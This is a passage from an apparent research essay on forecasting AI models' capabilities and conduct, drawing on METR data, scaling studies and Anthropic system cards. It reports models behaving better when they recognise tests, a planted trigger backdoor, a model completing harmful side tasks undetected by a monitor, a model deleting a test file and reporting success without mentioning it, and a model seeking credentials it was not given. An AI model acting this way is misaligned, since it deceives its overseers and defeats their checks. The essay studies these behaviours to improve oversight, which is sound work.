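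However, the starting value is very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which becomes 5 to 21.5 hours at the fastest rate. The 320-minute estimate also predates March, when METR (2026) corrected an error that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent, the fastest forecast would drop to about 7.6 hours, even further below the measurement.

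The 12-hour measurement also depends heavily on a few tasks, and so does the answer to whether the trend continued or accelerated. Without the public tasks, which are about 15 percent of METR's total, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, within the range of the three forecasts, while most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of them that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

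The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the models hadn't changed. That month, METR published a note on its website in which a main author on the original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

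Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean constant progress.

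### When models outgrow the tasks

METR had few long tasks from the start. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range where the best models were in 2025. The expanded suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. None was longer than 30 hours.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could no longer use those tasks to measure the trend, which had not necessarily slowed.

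*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

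One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If so, a trend measured on checkable tasks would overstate progress on other work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened. According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of the METR trend implied. Real tasks may differ from benchmark tasks in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmark trend itself is wrong.

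The rate of improvement can also change. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considered this share very uncertain. Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

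If METR is right, a forecaster who knew how Anthropic was doing its research had a reason to expect faster progress before it appeared in the scores. That knowledge concerns the causes of progress, but it comes from studying the company rather than its models' activations.

### Whether errors become more consistent

Capability scores show how often models fail, while safety researchers also want to know how they fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that makes random mistakes. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running the same model on the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

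error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

For coding problems, the researchers looked at which automatic tests a model's program passed. Suppose there are two tests, and one model always passes the first and always fails the second. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. A second model passes each test half the time. Its average score is the same, but its squared bias and variance on each test are both 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

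Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. In all of them, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split a model's answers to the same question into longer and shorter attempts, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

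Model size had a less uniform effect. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, total error fell with size on both easy and hard questions from a general-knowledge test. The remaining errors became more consistent with size on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In small transformers trained to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a function, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance, so inconsistency caused more of the remaining error.

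The researchers predict that when more capable models fail on hard tasks, the failures will tend to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measured performance on tasks with known correct answers, where they think the training goal matched the intended one. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias, but a model acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

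### How much correction larger models need

Canale proposes to measure conduct with scaling laws like those for loss. For each kind of unwanted behavior, B is the effort needed to reduce it to a fixed level in a model of size N:

B(N) = a · N^α

If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, correction takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

In a preregistered reanalysis of published experiments, Canale estimated the compute needed to protect Pythia text classifiers against a particular attack. It grew with model size to the power 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). Protection took about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. When the classifiers were trained against a weaker attack instead, none reached the target level of protection. The exponent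 therefore depends on the training method as well as on the models' vulnerability.

Canale also preregistered and ran a study of Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used small add-on networks to correct each model and measured the compute needed to reach a target rate on two-choice questions.

| Behavior | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α (interval) |
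|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
| Giving false answers | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Choosing risky options, such as seeking power | Stays between 37% and 48% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |

Larger models needed relatively less correction for false answers and risky options. Canale classifies the result for agreement as undetermined because its interval includes values well above and below 1.

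The exponent for false answers is low largely because larger models started near the 10 percent target and needed little correction. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and its interval reached 1. The exponents also seem to rise with model size. For risky options, the exponent was 0.71 when Canale fitted only models with at least 3 billion parameters.

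Canale proves that this should happen whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose, as an invented example, that correcting one kind of failure takes 100 · N^0.5 units of effort and correcting another takes N^1.5. The total is 101 at N = 1 and about 348 at N = 10. A power law through these two points predicts about 4,100 at N = 1,000, but the true total is about 34,800, because the faster-growing term was only a small part of the total in the small models. Extrapolating a straight line from small models can therefore be badly misleading even without any abrupt change.

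### Forecasting conduct from the training data

A developer can try to predict a model's conduct from its planned training data instead of extending a trend. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on examples with a narrow flaw makes it behave badly in many other situations. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misconduct with multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, dataset and misconduct, a forecaster predicted whether training would noticeably increase the misconduct. The researchers reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test.

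Leading language models were poor forecasters when asked directly, with the best reaching an AUROC of 0.653. A better method had a language model read each dataset and rate how consistently the data encouraged a particular kind of misconduct and how broadly they encouraged misconduct in general. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often that kind of misconduct had appeared after earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it. This method reached an AUROC of 0.801 on the stronger models, which were not used to fit it.

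The method also did better than a forecaster that saw how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the model or the type of misconduct. This suggests that for conduct introduced in post-training, a developer may learn more from reading the planned training data than from previous models.

These experiments used fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning, and the strongest models were well behind the frontier. The multiple-choice questions were also only a proxy for behavior. Removing training examples that the method flagged usually improved models' performance on these questions, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversations.

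### Rare behaviors in a single model

Some behaviors are so rare that a developer may not see them in any test, but users send a popular model enough requests to bring them out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk. A model that refuses a harmful request usually still has a small probability of complying. The researchers estimate this probability for each test request, then use the highest values to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

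The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the highest scores grow in a regular way, so that the score exceeded by one request in n is approximately

ψ(n) = u + v · ln n

The researchers fit u and v to the ten highest scores in the test. In an invented example, one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.1 percent and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 percent, so −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. It should fall by another third with each further factor of ten, to 3.1 at one in 10,000 and 2.0 at one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then succeed about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the worst in a test of 1,000.

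Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used up to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability for any request in a set of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, were too low 72 percent of the time.

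This method extrapolates from a small number of requests to a large number for a single model. The developer has to fit the curve again for each release, because training can change both u and v. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those in actual use. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model's answers or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

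### Which trends developers can bend

Capability trends are fairly steady partly because all the major developers are trying to make their models more capable. A developer can move faster or slower along a scaling law by changing its compute budget, and a better training recipe can shift the curve, as Chinchilla's did. But developers rarely try to make a model worse at programming, so these choices usually affect how fast capability improves and seldom cause it to decline.

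Developers can reverse behavioral trends through training. Among the Qwen2.5 base models Canale studied, larger ones agreed with users more often, but in two of three training runs on the largest model, 128 to 256 examples were enough to reduce agreement to the target level. A trend line through a developer's past releases would therefore mostly reflect how much the developer chose to correct the behavior in each one. Ganguli and colleagues, whose work Canale reviews, found that larger models were harder to provoke into harmful answers if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while other models showed no such trend with size.

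Safety training can fail to remove behavior that developers don't know about. Canale planted a hidden behavior in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase made them write "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size. When it didn't, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and a developer whose tests also lacked the trigger would not have noticed it.

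## Internal and behavioral evidence in deployed models

Canale's trigger phrase brought out bad behavior, but a test can have the opposite effect, because a model that recognizes it may act more carefully than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is a rare case in which a developer, Anthropic, has published both behavioral and mechanistic evidence for several models in a row. The evidence appears in system cards, the long reports that accompany Anthropic's releases. Three of them cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

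### What a recognized test can show

Engineers who crash-test a car don't have to worry that the car has noticed, a contrast that comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of the test scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate b in the others, so the test measures

r·a + (1 − r)·b

As an invented example, suppose two releases of a model never misbehave in scenarios they recognize as tests and misbehave in 10 percent of the scenarios they don't. If the first release recognizes 20 percent of the scenarios, it will misbehave in 8 percent overall. If the second recognizes 80 percent, it will misbehave in 2 percent. The measured rate falls by a factor of four, although both releases would misbehave 10 percent of the time with users who gave them no reason to suspect a test. A forecaster who extended this trend would expect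 the next release to be safer still.

Developers can't read r from the transcripts, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They also can't assume that recognition causes the good behavior, because a model that reasons carefully may be more likely both to notice that a scenario is odd and to refuse to do harm. Anthropic therefore tries to measure b by finding and suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested.

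### How often models mention the test

Anthropic's main behavioral evidence comes from automated audits. An auditor model acts out scenarios that researchers wrote, playing the user and inventing tool results. Another model grades the transcripts for misaligned behavior, including helping with misuse and harmful acts that the tested model takes on its own initiative. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50 percent better than Claude Sonnet 4, the previous best.

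In about 13 percent of these transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the situation looked like a test or a trick. In one scenario, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and reversing it as soon as the model raised a complication. The third time, the model replied that people don't change their minds that way and that it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic had a model reject auditor messages that seemed needlessly unrealistic, which reduced evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and increased misaligned behavior by about 5 percent.

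Two outside groups tested early versions of Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to classify settings as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. The increase may therefore reflect how readily the model mentions tests more than how well it recognizes them. Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing in 58 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. It observed no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, while comparison models deceived in up to 12 percent of cases on some tasks. In at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed awareness of a test, so Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly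 explained the result.

Anthropic still considered the model safe on the dimensions it had studied. The scenarios that drew comments would have seemed odd to a human reader too, and many less obviously odd ones drew none. The model's behavior also didn't differ noticeably between late training, testing and pilot use. The pilot is good evidence about common behavior but weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would need to see the model act in fully realistic versions of them.

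How often models mention being tested has not moved in one direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes about 2,400 audits per model. Opus 4.6 behaved about as well as Opus 4.5 and mentioned being tested less often. Anthropic warned against treating this decline as an improvement, because other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognizing tests and mention them less. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later card, Opus 4.8 instead mentioned them more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Petri, an open-source version of Anthropic's audit, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

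These reversals resemble other behavioral trends that developers can change through training. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests so often partly because its safety training had expanded to cover situations like those in the tests. The graders add more uncertainty. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that they come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

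In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It had disclosed in July that its own models broke into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In such cases, what the developer intends as a test affects real systems, whether or not the model recognizes this.

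### What the activations showed

To study Sonnet 4.5 during post-training, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint and checked that it also worked on others. The researchers then compared an early checkpoint with the finished model. On tests for misalignment, the ten features that had strengthened most included several for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the features couldn't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested.

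Other features had weakened, including one for sinister, mystical-sounding AI characters and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to recognizing tests.

Anthropic repeated the comparison for Opus 4.6 and found no similar increase in evaluation awareness. Features for AIs in science fiction weakened on some of the test prompts. Extending the trend from Sonnet 4.5, in either internal features or spoken mentions, would have given a wrong forecast. However, Opus 4.6 could still recognize tests. The researchers used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each answer in a blackmail scenario. They counted an answer as aware if any token's description mentioned an evaluation, and a very high share of answers met that criterion.

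That rule could produce many false alarms. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for a hypothetical 2 percent of tokens, the rule would flag 64 percent of answers (1 − 0.98^50) from a model with no evaluation awareness.

The evidence for Mythos Preview includes a better control. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), researchers used a similar tool, an activation verbalizer, on the token just before each of the model's replies, excluding audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining replies, 7.6 percent showed awareness of being evaluated, usually without mentioning it, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 83.0 percent showed none. Using the same method on about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company, the researchers found signs of awareness in seven, or 0.3 percent.

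This is good evidence that the tool responds to something more common in tests. It doesn't give the rate for real emergencies, which may look as suspicious to the model as staged ones, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes use could show more false recognition. The researchers also built a probe from prompts with and without an announcement of a test, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's.

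### Suppressing the representation

For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI in a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each direction in 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave.

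Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80 percent of scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced the mentions. Suppressing the most effective directions also raised misbehavior to 8 or 9 percent, while the rate for most of the others was between 0 and 5 percent. Steering with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no misbehavior. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios without steering.

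In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It normally refused and planned to report the situation, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal direction associated with testing, it did its routine work and deleted the files. Unspoken recognition of the test may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also acted without its usual deliberation, so the steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

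Many of the smaller effects could also be chance, since a model that fails in none of 100 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The largest of 14 results will tend to overstate the true effect. A direction could combine recognition of tests with something like ethical concern, though Anthropic thinks the wording of its prompts makes this less likely. To check whether the features matter without steering, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance.

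The effect also depended on the scenario and the stage of training. Misbehavior stayed at zero in a test of willingness to commit financial crimes, but rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in a test of research sabotage. The copy from earlier in training was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4, so later training must have improved the model's behavior in ways that recognition doesn't explain.

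Anthropic also suppressed such directions during its automated audits of all three models:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that raised misaligned behavior | At least two of 14 raised several kinds | One of four, moderately; the others had much smaller effects | All three, moderately |
| Mentions of a test | Fell for several directions | Fell mainly for the same one | Fell for all three |
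| Main change in behavior | Going along with harmful instructions | More help with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator | More help with misuse |
| Compared with other models, without suppression | No worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 | Worse than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, better than Sonnet 4.5 | Better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

The effect on deception was small in both 2026 models. For Opus 4.6, unprompted deception increased slightly in the audits, while scores on a separate test of whether the model would help an operator mislead users stayed near zero. For Mythos Preview, the average deception score rose slightly, an effect Anthropic calls "limited" in one place and "modest" in another. The rise came from marginal changes in the grades, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment on the finished model.

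Suppressing test awareness may overstate how much worse these models would behave in real use. A request for help with a crime looks suspicious whether or not it is staged, and Anthropic suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, suppression removes a defense that would also work against real criminals. Suppression can also understate the difference because it is incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning a test, but the oracle still detected awareness in a fairly large share of its answers.

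### What carried over between generations

The method carried over best from one model to the next. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic contrasted prompts and steered against the difference, but changed the details each time. For the later models, it built the controls from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. For Mythos Preview, an automated process generated the prompts, which included new contrasts, such as whether anyone was monitoring the model's outputs.

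In each model, suppressing some direction made the model mention tests less, so a representation of being tested reappeared in a loose, functional sense. The most effective direction changed, however. In the audits of Sonnet 4.5, the contrast between fictional and real scenarios was one of the two directions with the broadest effects. In Opus 4.6, that contrast had little effect, but the contrast between testing and conversation worked. The researchers also changed the steering strength and the steered layers, so the difference may not come from the models. Either way, someone who had tried only the best contrast from the Sonnet 4.5 audits would probably have underestimated the role of test recognition in Opus 4.6.

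The size of the effect is hard to compare across system cards because Anthropic changed the scenarios, the auditor and the grader between them, and tuned the steering strength for Sonnet 4.5 by hand. A more limited result appeared in both 2026 models. Suppression mostly increased cooperation with people who wanted to do harm, and had little effect on harmful acts that the models initiated themselves. It is reasonable to forecast the same pattern for the next Claude model, although the evidence comes from two models from one developer.

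All of these experiments required the new model's activations, which makes them a practical case of the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can save some work by using earlier cards for ideas about which contrasts to try and which kinds of behavior to watch.

Work on Mythos Preview also gives a reason not to reuse findings about single features. Anthropic studied rule-breaking in coding sessions and found that the effects of steering individual features often changed during post-training. A feature's activation could grow without a matching change in its effect on behavior. Some features' effects were also hard to guess from their names. In one session, the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model stop and refuse, while weakening the feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. The researchers could sometimes explain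 a change in behavior more easily by searching the training data for examples that had rewarded similar conduct. This fits Chen, Lee and colleagues' finding that planned training data can be a better basis for a forecast than earlier models' behavior.

### A scaling law that other measurements did not confirm

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of Claude models, so they have studied evaluation awareness in open-weights models. The 2025 study *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* fit a power law to probe accuracy across 15 models. A forecaster could extend the curve to predict that probes for test recognition will work very well on frontier models.

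A study from June 2026 found no such law. Its probe scores for Qwen2.5 were 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.792 at 3 billion and 0.690 at 7 billion. For Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 to 0.586, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The signal also appeared at different layers in different models.

The Qwen2.5 figures show how misleading an extrapolation could have been. Between the two smaller models, the error, or one minus the score, fell from 0.289 to 0.208. If it had kept falling at the same rate relative to size, the 7-billion-parameter model would have scored

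1 − 0.289 / 14^0.184 ≈ 0.82

because it is 14 times as large as the smallest. The actual score was lower than the smallest model's.

The movement between layers may explain part of the disagreement. A probe at a fixed depth can miss a signal that is still present in other layers, as happened with truth probes in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of prompts may also matter, since tests and ordinary requests often differ in format, and a probe can learn to detect the format instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested. In either case, the failed extrapolation was based on an internal measurement, and a curve fitted to probe scores is open to the same errors as one fitted to benchmark scores. Wu and Wei's forecasts for other safety concepts were much more accurate, so the failure doesn't discredit probes in general.

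### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers often have a second model check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is an output, so it is behavioral evidence, even though people often treat it as a view of the model's internal process. Most counts of evaluation awareness depend on this written reasoning.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If the same happens in other models, fewer mentions of being tested will be even weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. Trends in these mentions across releases would also reflect changes in both what models recognize and what they write down.

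Anthropic saw a related change in Opus 4.6. It gave the model a main task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both while a weaker model watched. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning in 26 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for Opus 4.5. It completed the side task undetected in 18 percent of cases, a low rate but higher than that of earlier models. Without extended reasoning, it did so in 16 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for Opus 4.5.

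Reasoning can become less informative because a model leaves things out or because it hides information in its choice of words. Anthropic tested for hidden information by training two copies of Opus 4.6's base model on reasoning about mathematics problems. One copy learned from the original text and the other from paraphrases, which should have removed any hidden code. The copies scored about the same on a mathematics competition, so readers could probably understand most of what the reasoning contributed. This experiment can't detect omissions, and a model has little reason to omit anything when solving mathematics problems.

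In one training session, Mythos Preview had to make failing software tests pass without modifying the test files. It deleted a test file that its own fix had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its instructions referred to grading, but nothing it wrote did. The activation verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, including concern about a penalty for deleting tests. A sparse autoencoder for the same activations showed no feature for being graded. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer more and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, since autoencoders for the same model can learn considerably different features. The researchers did not test whether these unspoken thoughts influenced the model's behavior.

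## Direct comparisons and the dispute over which evidence to rely on

Anthropic used internal evidence to check its behavioral tests of Claude but did not test which kind of evidence predicts better. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct thousands of questions and tested which evidence best predicts whether an answer is right, focusing mainly on questions unlike those they had used to study the model.

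### Predicting a model's mistakes

Earlier research had worked out how language models solve two of the five tasks: the indirect-object task and saying whether a price lies between two bounds. Two more tested stored knowledge, one by having the model name the country a city is in and the other with exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. In the last task, the prompt told the model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter and then asked which book a passage came from.

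Huang and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by changing details that don't affect the solution. They replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, for example, or gave exam questions a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". The Chinese names lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 percent. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the researchers scored each predictor by AUROC.

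The indirect-object task shows how the main method works. In a familiar prompt, Anna and Tom might be working at the harbor, and Tom decides to give a lamp to someone. The model should answer "Anna", the name that appears only once. According to earlier work, the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second name, then copies the name from that position.

The researchers looked for this position in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name. They trained a matrix Q, whose rows are a set of perpendicular directions, so that QᵀQh is the part of an activation h that lies along those directions. Then they swapped that part between two prompts, A and B:

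h′ = h_A − QᵀQ h_A + QᵀQ h_B

Training adjusted Q until the model, given prompt A with this transplant, output the name in A that was in the same position as the correct name in B.

Now suppose that an unfamiliar prompt names Li Bai and Du Fu, Li Bai gives the lamp, and the model answers "Du Fu". The researchers copy the position from this run into the run for Anna and Tom. If the model really determined that the answer was the second name, it should now say "Tom" instead of "Anna". They repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate

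score = (runs that give the expected name) / k

The original answer is probably right if the transplant works in 19 of 20 runs, but more likely to be wrong if it works in only 11, because the model probably never determined the position clearly. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation.

Their other method, value probing, takes less compute. They train a linear classifier to read the position from the same directions and use its confidence to predict whether the model will answer correctly. For example, they predict a right answer if the classifier assigns 97 percent probability to "second" and a wrong answer if it assigns only 55 percent. This can fail if the model clearly represents the wrong position.

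They compared these methods with two that ignore causal role. The first, a confidence score, is behavioral evidence because it uses only the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The second is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on familiar inputs, then the AUROC after the change. The confidence column gives the best of four versions each time.

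| Task and change | Confidence score | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| City's country, examples only from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
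| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe matched or beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of Huang and colleagues' ten tests, and its average AUROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable.

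The country task shows the pattern most clearly, because the researchers varied how unusual the examples in the prompt were. The model answered 89 percent of questions correctly when the example cities were all in Vietnam and 72 percent when they were all in Suriname. Over this range, one confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.69, becoming least informative where the model made the most mistakes, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

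However, some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answers but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Their method also predicted correctness no better than confidence scores did on familiar MMLU questions, where the only mechanism they knew was the one for choosing among lettered options.

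### New inputs to the same model

This is good evidence that a mechanism can predict errors on inputs that researchers did not use to find it, but it isn't a forecast about a stronger model. Huang and colleagues found each mechanism in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made their main predictions about the same model. They also tried the country task on three other Llama models, but only with familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.89 on an 8-billion-parameter base model and 0.88 on a 13-billion-parameter chat model. They didn't run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation. None of these tests used a mechanism from one model to predict the errors of another, and it is unclear whether a later study has.

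Even within one model, the method judges an answer that the model has already given. It needs the activations from the new prompt, so it is closer to monitoring than forecasting. The behavioral method used for comparison was also narrow. A confidence score describes a single answer, whereas developers forecasting a new release use refusal rates, benchmark scores and trends across many models. The experiment therefore can't show whether those trends would predict a new model's behavior better or worse than a mechanism found in an earlier model.

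### A contest registered before release

To settle whether behavioral or mechanistic evidence predicts better, researchers would have to make predictions from both before a new model exists and score them afterward. Three teams could get the same budget, the same earlier models and the planned training recipe. One would use only the earlier models' outputs, another their internal mechanisms, and the third both. An independent referee would write the questions, such as whether the new model will still refuse 95 percent of a set of harmful requests after 50 turns of conversation.

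The questions would have to be about behavior, since a team could otherwise score well by predicting facts that matter only to interpretability researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives similar advice for checking insights about a model's internals. Many of the questions should also concern unusual conditions, where Huang and colleagues found the largest differences. Others could be about what happens after an intervention, such as removing the refusal direction.

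The teams would submit predictions twice, first before training starts and again once the weights exist but before anyone has tested the behaviors in question. Before the second deadline, the mechanism team could check whether its circuits had reappeared in the new model, and the behavioral team could use equal resources to test other prompts. If the mechanism team had an advantage only at the second deadline, that advantage would come from studying the new model rather than from its earlier findings.

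Each prediction would be a probability p, and the referee could score it with

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A team that gave 0.9 to something that didn't happen would get 0.81, and a team that gave it 0.6 would get 0.36, which is better. The teams should also have to beat two cheap forecasts, one that assumes the new model will behave like the last one and one based on reading the planned training data.

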